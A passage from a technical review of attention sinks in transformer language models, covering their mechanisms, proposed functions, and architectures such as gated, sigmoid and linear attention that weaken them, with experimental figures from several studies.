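Sun and colleagues explain the trend by geometry, since a head with few dimensions has little room to keep the sink's key apart from the rest. But the models with smaller heads also had less total attention capacity and predicted text less well. They therefore ran a second series that kept the number of heads times the dimensions per head at 4,096. The sink ratio still rose, from 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions to 52.1% with 16 heads of 256. At 16 dimensions, however, it was 30.8%, three times the figure in the first series, so lower capacity accounts for part of the original trend. The second series also showed that large activations don't guarantee sinks,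 since the model with 512 heads had activations as large as 1,205 but few sinks.

### Why the values grow so large

Normalisation discards the length of a vector, so once a few coordinates dominate, making them larger hardly changes what an attention block receives. The values nevertheless reach the thousands. One explanation concerns gradients, the signals that determine how training changes the weights. Every later token that attends to the first one sends a gradient back to it, and these gradients accumulate. Following Chen and colleagues, McClendon and colleagues give a limit on the gradient that reaches the first token's vector x:

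‖gradient before normalisation‖ ≤ γ ‖gradient after normalisation‖ / rms(x)

Here γ is the largest scale factor in the normalisation step and rms(x) is the root mean square of the vector's coordinates. Doubling the vector's size halves the limit. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* adds that the same disturbance changes a long vector's direction less than a short one's, so a long vector keeps its direction more easily during training.

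McClendon and colleagues tested the inverse relation between the gradient and the root mean square by deleting large coordinates one at a time in a trained model. The product of the two stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. This supports the relation, but it doesn't show that training produces massive activations because they protect the first token.

Weight decay's role in limiting their growth is better established. This standard part of training pulls all weights towards zero at every step. In the 7-billion-parameter model of Sun and colleagues, the largest activation was 3,818 with weight decay and 12,275 without it. McClendon and colleagues found that the peak size is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the decay setting, so quadrupling the setting roughly halves the peak.

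Within limits, stronger weight decay produces more sinks, the opposite of its effect on the size of massive activations. Turning weight decay off lowered the sink ratio that Sun and colleagues measured from 46.0% to 33.8%. In the 60-million-parameter models that Gu and colleagues trained, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the sink rate from 18.18% to 41.08%. Setting it to 5.0 eliminated the sink but also ruined the model's predictions. The size of the massive activations is therefore a poor guide to how many heads have sinks.

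Chance determines which coordinates carry them. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia-410m, a small open model, that differed only in random seed. No two runs shared any of their three largest coordinates. In the run they followed in detail, the three coordinates that ended up largest were already the largest after about 4,000 of 143,000 steps.

### Models that depend on the BOS token

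This pathway works for almost any first token, but training can tie the sink to one particular token. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model on text that always began with BOS. When BOS was removed, the sink disappeared and the model's loss rose to 7.56. A model trained without BOS had a loss of only 2.70 on text without it, so such text is not harder in itself.

In another version, BOS marked the start of each document, and tokens could attend only within their own document. Training sequences could still start in the middle of a document, so some of the training text had no BOS before it. Removing BOS from this model weakened the sink but did not eliminate it, and the loss hardly changed. Models therefore seem to depend on BOS when they have never been trained on text without it.

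The rise in loss doesn't prove that the model needs its sink, because removing BOS also gives the model a kind of input it has never seen. Measurements on larger open models in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, on texts of up to 64 tokens, help to separate the two:

| Model | Sink rate with BOS | Without BOS | Loss with BOS | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.69% | 89.40% | 2.66 | 2.79 |
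| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.32% | 79.49% | 3.22 | 3.32 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.45% | 1.87% | 2.44 | 2.39 |

Mistral 7B lost nearly all its sinks, but its predictions improved slightly. So a model can lose its sink without the damage Barbero and colleagues saw, at least on short texts. In the Llama models, almost all of the difference was in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the sink rate of Llama 3.1 8B was 95.39% with BOS and 95.35% without it, because by then the model had formed a sink on whatever token came first.

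The paper attributes Mistral's dependence on BOS to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only a limited distance back, so later tokens lose access to BOS during training. The way training sequences open is a simpler explanation. Small models that Gu and colleagues trained with such a window still formed a sink on the first token of texts without BOS, and the model of Barbero and colleagues came to depend on BOS without any window. In models that mix sliding-window and full attention, according to the same paper, only the layers with full attention have a sink at the first position.

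BOS also makes the sink form sooner. After 20 billion training tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model had a sink rate of 36.33% when trained with BOS and 10.34% without it. After 100 billion tokens, the rates were 76.58% and 79.89%.

### A different circuit in GPT-2

Besides its learned vector for each position, GPT-2 has a query bias, a constant vector that it adds to every query in a head. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, show that these two components produce much of its sink. If b is the query bias, the score that token i gives to token j includes the term

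b · kⱼ

where kⱼ is token j's key before the model adds any key bias. This term doesn't depend on i, so a key that points in the same direction as b gets a higher score from every token.

The first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with three massive activations, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In most heads from the fourth layer on, the key computed from this signal points in nearly the same direction as the query bias. For keys at other positions, the alignment with the query bias tends to be negative.

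Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the circuit by changing one part at a time while the smallest GPT-2 processed 300 texts of 40 tokens. They measured how much attention the second half of each text gave to the first token:

| Change | Average attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| First token's own vector set to zero | 0.561 |
| Vector for position 1 replaced by that for position 2 | 0.017 |
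| Processed signals of positions 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 |
| Unprocessed position vectors swapped at the same point | 0.557 |
| Query bias set to zero | 0.251 |
| Key weights for the three large coordinates set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 |

The sink therefore depends on the position signal after the feed-forward block has processed it, and very little on which token comes first. But 45% of the attention remains without the query bias, so other components must contribute, as Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge.

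GPT-2 and Llama both use an early feed-forward block to create massive activations and a key that most queries match. They differ in what distinguishes the first token and in how queries come to match its key. None of these parts is necessary in every model. Many models with sinks have no query bias. Gu and colleagues also measured a sink rate of 20.35% in a small model with no positional information other than the mask, compared with 18.18% in their standard version.

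An attention sink can form even when the first token is not isolated. Gu and colleagues trained a model in which the first five tokens could all attend to one another. A sink still formed on one of the five, together with massive activations.

The effects of intervening on a trained model also depend on its architecture. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, clamped the three coordinates with massive activations in Llama 3 8B, and the sink disappeared. Li found that GPT-2 and Pythia-410m produce their sinks by other means and suggests that this is due to the type of normalisation, which only rescales a vector in Llama but also subtracts its mean in the other two. Three models are too few to confirm this, since they also differ in size and in how they represent position.

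The clamping result is consistent with Sun and colleagues' results from models trained with sandwich normalisation. A trained Llama model relies on its massive activations, but a model that can't form them during training develops a sink in another way. For the same reason, Ran-Milo and colleagues warn that removing one component from an architecture may not prevent sinks. They suggest that sinks keep returning because they meet a computational need. If so, another mechanism can meet that need. Sun and colleagues also trained a model with gated attention, which can reduce a head's output directly, and it had a sink ratio of 4.5% and a perplexity of 10.0.

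## What the sink does for the model

Researchers have proposed several purposes for attention sinks. The oldest proposal is the no-op account, in which a head puts attention it doesn't need on a token that adds almost nothing to its output. Researchers later proposed that idle heads keep tokens from blending together, that sinks help a model focus on nearby words, and that some sinks pass on useful information.

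### A switch for idle heads

If a sink switches a head off, the head should attend to the sink only when the head's function doesn't apply. Barbero and colleagues found a head in Google's Gemma 7B that behaves this way. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to BOS.

Guo and colleagues identified a similar head in the 17th layer of Llama 2 7B. Its attention concentrated on the first token when the model read Wikipedia prose, but not when it read code from GitHub. When they set the head's output to zero, the model's prediction loss rose substantially on code but barely changed on prose. Many other heads also switch between active and idle states, though the conditions for switching are often harder to describe.

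To see how a head learns to switch, Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial language of 64 characters. The next character usually depends only on the current one. The exceptions follow three trigger characters, "t", "e" and the space. The character after a trigger copies the one before it, so "a" then "t" is followed by another "a". The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to BOS everywhere else. Removing the attention block made copying worse than random guessing but had no effect on the other predictions, which the feed-forward block handled alone.

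The sink kept growing long after the model had almost fully learned the task. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which training moves attention towards a token whose value vector does little harm, and the extra attention then pushes that value vector to shrink further.

Their simplified analysis helps to explain why a large share of attention is useful. Suppose that BOS has a score of α and a value vector β, and that n other tokens have scores of zero and value vectors that add up to m. The head's output is

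(eᵅ β + m) / (eᵅ + n)

If β equals −m / eᵅ, the output is zero for any α, so the head can be idle without a strong sink. This requires m to be constant, as the analysis assumes. In real text, m changes with the context, so a fixed β can't cancel it. A high α avoids this problem because when BOS receives 99% of the attention, the other value vectors contribute only a hundredth of their average, whatever they contain.

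Guo and colleagues saw the same development in OLMo-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints. On a short test text, the first token and the full stops soon received more than 90% of the attention in one late layer. The value vectors of these tokens shrank between training steps 10,000 and 100,000.

### A brake on mixing

Barbero and colleagues offer a reason why a model would benefit from so many idle heads. Attention computes averages, and after many layers of averaging, tokens that started with different vectors can end up with similar ones. They call this over-mixing. In the extreme case, rank collapse, all tokens have the same vector. Representational collapse is a weaker condition, in which the last two tokens of a text become almost indistinguishable:

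‖vₙ − vₙ₋₁‖ < Δ

Here vₙ is the last token's vector after the final layer and Δ is a small number. Long contexts make collapse more likely. If a head spreads its attention evenly, its output for the 1,000th token is the average of 1,000 value vectors. Its output for the 1,001st token is the average of the same 1,000 and one more, so the two outputs are nearly identical. The residual stream counteracts this by preserving each token's own vector, but every layer adds more averages to it. The model predicts the next word from the last token's vector, so a collapse would leave the model with little information about what that token was.

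To quantify mixing, Barbero and colleagues ask how much a small change in token i's initial vector xᵢ can alter token j's final vector yⱼ. For a model with L layers, they prove a bound of the form

‖∂yⱼ / ∂xᵢ‖ ≤ Cᴸ Σ a(j, k₁) a(k₁, k₂) … a(k_L₋₁, i)

The constant C limits how much any layer can amplify a change. The factor a(j, k) is the attention from token j to token k in one layer, summed over all heads, plus a term for the residual stream if j and k are the same token. The sum includes every path information can take from i to j, moving to another token or staying in place at each layer.

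A sink makes the terms of this sum smaller. Suppose a path crosses two layers with a weight of 0.2 in each, and so contributes 0.04. If a sink takes 80% of the attention in both layers and the other weights shrink in proportion, each weight falls to 0.04 and the path contributes 0.0016, which is 1/25 as much. BOS attends only to itself, so none of these paths can run through it, and attention to it spreads no information from the rest of the context.

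The bound is only an upper limit, so the real effect could be much smaller with or without a sink. Barbero and colleagues therefore measured the effect directly by changing one word in a text and comparing the vectors inside Gemma 7B before and after. The change affected the vectors of other tokens less when the text began with BOS than when it did not.

The theory predicts this, but a model that has always seen BOS can malfunction without it, and the change might then spread for other reasons. Llama 3.1 8B would be a cleaner test because it keeps almost all of its sinks without BOS. If the sink is what limits mixing, removing BOS from that model should make little difference.

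Sinks also grow with model size and training length, as the theory predicted. This is weaker evidence, because a model with more layers or a longer context may also have more heads that aren't needed at a given token.

### A task that requires a sink

Even a useful sink may be only one of several solutions that training could find. But *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a task that softmax attention can't solve without a sink.

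The task is a simplified version of what the apostrophe head does. Each input begins with BOS, and one later token, at a random position j, is a trigger. Three coordinates of each token's vector identify it as BOS, trigger or ordinary, and the rest hold random content, except in BOS, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except BOS:

yⱼ = (x₂ + x₃ + … + xⱼ) / (j − 1)

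At every other position it must output zero. The loss is the model's largest error at any position on any possible input.

The main theorem concerns a single softmax head. For any ε and δ above zero, if the loss is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the head gives BOS at least 1 − ε of the attention at every position except the trigger. A nearly perfect model must therefore have a nearly perfect sink. The proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

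1. The output at BOS must be zero, and BOS attends only to itself, so its value vector must be almost zero.
2. Suppose that the loss approaches zero, but that ordinary tokens still receive a fixed share of the attention at some position where the output should be zero. Their value vectors can't simply cancel out, because the output must also be zero in shorter texts with fewer of these tokens. The value matrix must therefore reduce each of these tokens almost to zero.
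3. This happens to tokens with a wide range of random content. Among them are two, z and z′, that differ clearly in one coordinate and agree in all others.
4. Put each of them between BOS and the same trigger. The correct outputs differ by (z − z′) / 2. But the value matrix has erased both tokens, so the model's outputs can differ only in how much of the trigger's value vector they include. For a suitable choice of coordinate, this can't produce the required difference.

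The head needs informative value vectors at the trigger, but the same vectors cause errors everywhere else unless the attention goes to a token that contributes nothing. This also gives a reason why real sinks have short value vectors.

Ran-Milo shows that the cause is normalisation, the requirement that the weights add up to a fixed total. ReLU attention has no such requirement. It replaces negative scores with zero, keeps positive ones as they are and, in this version, divides them by the number of tokens so far, excluding BOS. A head can then solve the task exactly. At the trigger, it gives BOS a score of 0 and every other token a score of 1. At all other positions it gives every token a score of 0, so the weights and the output are zero.

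Experiments on 16-token sequences agreed with the theory. Trained softmax models put nearly all their attention on BOS at ordinary positions, while ReLU models of similar accuracy put almost none there. Guo and colleagues had also found that ReLU attention eliminated the sink in their copying task.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position other than the trigger. In one trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention, while other heads had strong sinks.

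The theorem also covers only attention layers. In a full transformer, a feed-forward block could cancel an unwanted output, and a small error in one head may do no harm. Ran-Milo leaves open which other tasks require a sink. The theorem is good evidence that softmax makes sinks hard to avoid in heads that must switch off completely. It doesn't show how many heads in a language model must switch off completely, so it can't explain why most heads have sinks.

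### Models with few sinks

Sun and colleagues propose that sinks help with short-range prediction. They found that heads with sinks mostly attend to tokens near the current one. Much of language is predictable from nearby words, but a head has access to the entire context. The sink can absorb attention that would otherwise go to distant, irrelevant tokens.

However, a sink can't shift a head's attention from far tokens to near ones. The ratio between two softmax weights depends only on their own scores, so a sink reduces both weights by the same factor. It can only reduce the head's whole output, which increases the relative contribution of other heads. So the short-range account is a version of the no-op account, with a more specific claim about when heads should contribute little.

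To test their proposal, Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters and varied which positions in the text counted towards the training loss:

| Positions that counted | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 4,442 | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
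| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 30,634 | 10.0 |

When the early positions did not count, most sinks disappeared. Perplexity was worse than in the standard model (the third row) in only one of these four cases, the one with the fewest positions to learn from. In the other three, the largest activations grew eight to eleven times larger, further evidence that massive activations and sinks can occur separately. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks are essentially a by-product of learning to predict from short contexts.

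This is a problem for the over-mixing account. Averaging over a long context blurs tokens more, so models that learn only from long contexts should need sinks the most. The two teams agree that sinks become no rarer as the maximum length increases, but Barbero and colleagues did not vary the minimum length. The models with few sinks predict text just as well, so they must keep their tokens distinct by other means. Changing one word in their input would show whether they mix more than the standard model or limit mixing in another way. Until someone runs that test, the over-mixing account is a plausible description of what sinks do when present. But the stronger claim, that capable models with long contexts need sinks, looks wrong.

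The results don't contradict Ran-Milo's theorem. A sink ratio of 1.2% means roughly a dozen heads in a model of this size, and the theorem requires a sink in only one layer. The ratio also counts only heads that attend strongly to a sink on average, so it misses heads that do so only occasionally. The theorem doesn't cover models with gated attention, because the gate can switch a head off directly.

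Under standard training, sinks and good predictions go together. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training data to 200 billion tokens, the sink ratio rose from 46.0% to 63.3% and perplexity fell from 10.1 to 9.5. Sinks seem to be the solution that ordinary training produces, although other setups reach a similar perplexity with few sinks.

Ruscio and colleagues (2025) propose a more geometric explanation in *What Are You Sinking?* They argue that sinks provide fixed reference points for a stable coordinate system, and that the type of reference depends on how the model represents position. The models with few sinks limit this claim too, because even if a model needs such a reference, it doesn't need sinks in most of its heads to provide one.

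### Whether sinks carry information

In most of these accounts, it doesn't matter what the sink token contains. Su and colleagues go further and define a sink partly by its low information content. But whether a sink can carry information depends on where it is.

The causal mask prevents the first token from carrying any information about the rest of the prompt. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, confirmed that its vector hardly varies between inputs in two models that process images and text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They call the first token BOS in every model.

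Zhu and colleagues then changed the attention mask in a single layer so that the first token, BOS, could attend to every other token while the model processed the prompt. They left the mask unchanged for the other tokens. The BOS vector now included a weighted average of the prompt. To test whether it identified the input, they compared it with the average vectors of 500 different inputs. At the best layer, it was closest to the correct one 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL and 97% in Qwen3-VL, compared with 0.2% by chance.

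The change also improved the models' answers. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B's average score on four text benchmarks rose from 56.20 to 60.86, and Gemma 3 12B's rose from 68.03 to 70.78. On four benchmarks with images, four models gained between 1.2 and 1.7 points. Zhu and colleagues chose the layer separately for each model and benchmark, using a tenth of the data. However, on QuAC, a set of conversational questions, Llama scored lower with the change (48.73) than with a plain prompt and no change (51.60). Zhu and colleagues also note that an earlier method, OutRo, gained little from relaxing the mask alone on questions about video and sound.

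The modified BOS token received less attention, and the rest of the prompt received more. The drop was 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL but only 2 in Llama 3.1 8B, even though Llama's score improved more. Freed attention is therefore unlikely to explain all of the improvement. The information in BOS probably helps too, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It does show that later layers can use information stored at the sink's position, where an ordinary first token holds only its own identity.

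The first token's value vectors are short, so attending to it adds little to a head's output. Some heads in Qwen3-8B do use the first token's value vector, but it is almost the same in every prompt, so it can supply only a constant, such as a fixed adjustment to the head's output.

Later tokens that act as sinks, such as full stops, can attend to earlier text and so could hold information about it. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose that these sinks label groups of tokens, in a process they call "catch, tag, and release". Several tokens attend to the same sink, and the attention head adds the sink's value vector to each of them. This gives the tokens a shared label in the residual stream, and later layers can use that label to treat them as a group.

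Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-layer model that averages the numbers after a separator. For the input 5, 9, separator, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 4. In the first layer, the separator is a sink for the numbers that follow it and adds a large value to one coordinate of their vectors. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to every token with that large value, so the output is the average of 2, 4 and 6. For this to work, the separator's value vector has to be long, unlike that of a sink that acts as a no-op. The theorem shows that a model with certain weights can solve the task this way. It doesn't rule out other solutions, though Zhang and colleagues state that such tasks require the mechanism.

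One head in an early layer of Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, had two sinks. Its outputs fell into two groups, depending on which sink each token attended to, and similar groups were still visible in layer 17. So the labels that tokens get from sinks can persist through many layers, although this alone doesn't show that the model uses them.

To look for evidence that Phi-3 Medium uses its sinks, Zhang and colleagues removed half of the model's weights with three different methods. OATS preserved the weight structure that produces sinks, while Wanda and SparseGPT destroyed some of the sinks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the three compressed models scored about the same on the MMLU exam. With up to five examples, the OATS model scored highest, and the SparseGPT model did not improve at all. Labels could well help a model tell one example from the next, but the three methods also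 differ in what else they remove, so the lost sinks may not explain the difference in scores.

Zhang and colleagues expect the no-op account to hold for the first token, and they don't present their own account as a rival to it. The later version of their paper, *Attention Sinks*, describes the first token as a sink that doesn't depend on the prompt, and punctuation marks as sinks that do.

The idea that sinks give groups distinct labels is still in tension with Sun and colleagues' finding that, in Llama 2 7B, all tokens with massive activations have nearly identical vectors after normalisation. Such sinks would also have nearly identical value vectors, so they would give every group the same label. Distinct labels would have to come from layers before the massive activations form, or from another kind of sink. One candidate is the secondary sinks that Wong, Zhang and colleagues describe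 in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*. Most known sinks on later tokens resemble the BOS sink, emerging at the same layer and persisting through the network, but the paper reports that secondary sinks are fundamentally different.

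## Architectures that weaken or remove the sink

If heads use the sink mainly to switch themselves off, a model that gives them another way to do so should have weaker sinks. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) interprets sinks as a way to scale other tokens' contributions. Most alternatives to the sink provide a similar scale factor without needing a real token to absorb attention.

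### Adding a term to the softmax denominator

The smallest change is softmax-off-by-one, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023. It adds 1 to the denominator, so a token with score xᵢ gets the weight

αᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 now give weights of 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08, which add up to 0.92. Subtracting ten from every score, which would leave the weights of an ordinary softmax unchanged, lowers the total to about 0.0005. A head can therefore switch off by giving every token a low score. However, the 1 in the denominator is fixed, while the other terms grow in number as the text gets longer. To keep its total attention at 1%, a head has to give every token a score of about −11.5 if there are 1,000 tokens, and about −16.1 if there are 100,000.

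Xiao and colleagues point out that the added 1 is equivalent to an extra token whose key and value are all zeros, and they call this design a zero sink. They compared it with an ordinary model and with a model that had a learned sink token, a placeholder with its own trained vector at the start of every training text. Each model had 160 million parameters and read a book with room for 1,024 tokens in its cache. The perplexities depended on how many opening tokens stayed in the cache:

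| Model | None | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Zero sink | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The zero-sink model still relied on its first tokens, although it is unclear why losing them hurt it so much more than the ordinary model. In the third model, keeping only the sink token was enough. But this design gives the sink a dedicated token rather than removing it, much as a BOS token at the start of every training sequence does.

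Several later models keep the extra term in the denominator but let each head learn its size:

αᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(s) + exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

The learned number s works as a threshold. With s = 5, tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive only 7% of the attention in total, but an added token with a score of 8 receives about 95%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes such a bias in every head of its two open-weight models and says this lets a head give no attention to any token. *Heads of Security* (2026) adds that gpt-oss discards the sink's share without rescaling the remaining weights.

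The threshold is the same for every input, which may limit how well it replaces a sink. In *Affine-Scaled Attention*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) trained models with a learned bias. The first token received less attention than in ordinary models, but still a substantial amount. Their own method, which multiplies the softmax weights by a factor computed from the current token, reduced attention to the first token further.

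Evidence conflicts on whether gpt-oss still has a sink at its first token. Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that its real tokens have neither attention sinks nor massive activations, although they write in one caption that all four models they compared, including gpt-oss, have some degree of attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that gpt-oss still relies on massive activations at the BOS token. The learned bias has no value vector, so it can't add a constant to a head's output, but the BOS token could still do so. In the 20-billion-parameter version, the sink's strength rises and falls from layer to layer. This fits the architecture, which alternates between layers that attend to the whole context and layers limited to 128 tokens. Qiu and colleagues averaged their measurements over all layers, which could make such a sink look weaker.

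### Sigmoid attention

Sigmoid attention drops normalisation entirely and computes each weight from its own score:

αᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−xᵢ))

Sigmoid attention without normalization computes each token's weight from that token's score alone, so a score of −10 always gives a weight of about 0.00005. The weights don't have to add up to one, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. Gu and colleagues found that sinks disappeared in models with this kind of attention.

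However, early training becomes less stable. If all scores start near zero, every weight starts near 0.5, and the weights of 1,000 tokens add up to about 500 instead of 1. Qiu and colleagues (2026) attribute the instability to the resulting large outputs.

### Gated attention

Gated attention keeps the softmax and multiplies the head's output by a learned factor:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

The gate multiplies each coordinate of the attention head's output Y by its own factor between 0 and 1. The factors are σ(XW), where X holds the normalised vectors of the attending tokens, W is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function. The attention weights still sum to one, but when the gate is close to zero, the tokens they favour have little effect on the head's gated output.

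Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 variants. Their main comparison used models with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.54 billion are active for any token, trained on 400 billion tokens. The best gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Other gates had very different effects:

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
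|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On the output, one value per coordinate | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the output, one value per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

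The gate on the value vectors and the gate shared by all heads both shrink massive activations, but the first token still receives about 30% of the attention. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that sinks don't need massive activations.

The pattern also supports the no-op account. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token that a head reads from, so it can't switch the head off for one later token and leave it on for another. A gate shared across heads can't switch off one head while the others work. A gate that never falls below 0.5 can't switch off any head, and the sink in that model is almost as strong as without a gate. Only the gates that can switch off each head separately for each token nearly eliminate the sink.

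The lower perplexity is not good evidence that sinks harm predictions. The gate that stays above 0.5 achieved almost half of the improvement while leaving the sink in place, and normalising each head's output without a gate lowered perplexity to 5.847. Qiu and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the gain to the extra non-linear step between a head's value and output matrices, which otherwise act as a single linear map with limited capacity. A gate placed after the output matrix doesn't separate the two, and it barely helped, with a perplexity of 6.017. Extra parameters don't account for the gain. Adding 400 million parameters as feed-forward units lowered perplexity only to 5.964, while the gate with one value per head added just 1.6 million.

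Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, examined how the gate changes the head's output in a model with about 1 billion parameters. When many tokens attend to the same sink, their outputs vary together across the text. With all coordinates on the same scale, the patterns most closely aligned with sinks kept 74.0% of their variance after gating, while weakly aligned patterns kept 94.5%. Without this rescaling, both groups kept less than 5% of their energy, so most of the gate's effect is a general reduction in the output. They also found that the gate reduces the training signals that reach the first token through its value vector, which may help explain why massive activations stay small.

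### Linear attention and hybrids

Linear attention replaces the list of attention weights with a memory of fixed size. Each head stores a matrix S and updates it at every token. In Gated DeltaNet, the version that recent Qwen models use, the update and the output are

Sₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

where qₜ, kₜ and vₜ are the current token's query, key and value, I is the identity matrix, and αₜ and βₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. The head first shrinks the whole memory by the factor αₜ. It then looks up what is stored under the key kₜ and moves it towards the new value by the fraction βₜ. If the memory holds 3 under that key after shrinking, and the new value is 5, a βₜ of 0.5 changes the stored value to 4.

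The weights don't have to sum to one, so no token has to absorb unused attention. The first token also has no guaranteed advantage. With αₜ fixed at 0.99, its contribution would shrink to about 0.004% of its original size after 1,000 tokens, though a model can keep αₜ closer to 1. As *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes, the layer then normalises yₜ, which can enlarge even a faint match, and multiplies the result by a sigmoid gate. A head in this design can therefore also switch off when its gate is close to zero.

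Kimi Delta Attention, a variant from the team behind the Kimi models, gives each dimension of the memory its own rate of forgetting, so a head can keep some features while clearing others (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). It also has an output gate (*Super Apriel*, 2026).

A memory of fixed size can't reproduce every earlier token exactly, so hybrid models keep some layers with softmax attention, and sinks can still form there. Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared the options in models with 2 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. The hybrids had one softmax layer for every three linear layers:

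| Attention | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Softmax with output gate | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Linear | 510 | 1.933 |
| Hybrid | 1,800 | 1.926 |
| Hybrid with output gate | 1,100 | 1.921 |

The hybrids predicted text best and had much smaller activations than the softmax models. But activation size doesn't reliably indicate sink strength, so this comparison doesn't show how much attention the first token still receives in a hybrid's softmax layers.

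### Which released models use these designs

Alibaba's Qwen team has adopted both gating and linear attention. Qwen3-Next has an output gate, and Qiu and colleagues (2026) found weaker sinks in it than in the other models they examined. The largest activation in Qwen3-Next was 38.5, whereas the older Qwen3-235B had activations above 1,000 at the first token. The more recent Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every layer of gated softmax attention.

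Some other developers have chosen the learned bias. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a bias in each head, which lets the head's total attention fall close to zero. The earlier DeepSeek-V3 had both attention sinks and massive activations. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists several changes to V4's attention but doesn't mention dropping the bias, so the newer model probably has it too. According to Su and colleagues, MiMo-V2-Flash uses the same kind of bias as gpt-oss. The Kimi team developed Kimi Delta Attention, but this alone doesn't show that all current Kimi models use it.

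Developers of closed models don't disclose these details, and outsiders can't measure a sink without access to the attention weights. OpenAI's closed models may not have the bias found in gpt-oss. So when a closed model gives undue weight to early text, outsiders can't tell whether it has a strong sink. Open models with weak sinks are more useful because researchers can test whether removing the sink also makes a model use its context more evenly.

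### Low precision, stability and longer contexts

One practical reason to remove sinks is that massive activations make it hard to store a model's internal values with few bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. If these are spread evenly from −1,000 to 1,000, they are about 133 apart, and ordinary values such as 0.5 and 2 round to the same number.

An ordinary model depends on large activations, but a model with gated attention can do without most of them. When Qiu and colleagues (2026) capped activations at 100, the ordinary model failed to train. The gated model trained even with a cap of 10, and its loss rose only from 1.957 to 1.960.

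Removing the attention sink doesn't remove every large value. Both gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next still have what Qiu and colleagues call residual sinks, a few coordinates that are unusually large in nearly every token. To reduce these, the team added another gate after each normalisation step. A model with this gate lost 1.2 points when the team reduced its weights and activations to 4 bits. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next stores its residual stream in 8 bits with almost no loss in quality, which its developers attribute to gates in several parts of the network. The benefit of the attention gate alone is therefore unclear.

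Gated models also train stably at higher learning rates. Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and 48 layers on 400 billion tokens. Doubling the learning rate raised perplexity from 7.421 to 9.195 without a gate, but only from 7.288 to 7.325 with one. Smaller activations seem a likelier cause of this stability than the absence of a sink, because sandwich normalisation, which shrinks massive activations but hardly affects sinks, lowered the ungated model's perplexity to 7.407 at the higher rate.

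How a model limits its activations also affects how well it trains. When Qiu and colleagues (2026) replaced normalisation with DynamicTanh, the largest activation fell to 73, but the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216 and training succeeded only at the lowest learning rate they tried. Sun and colleagues had seen no such penalty, so the result depends on the training setup. Adding gates to both the attention output and DynamicTanh brought the loss down to 1.969.

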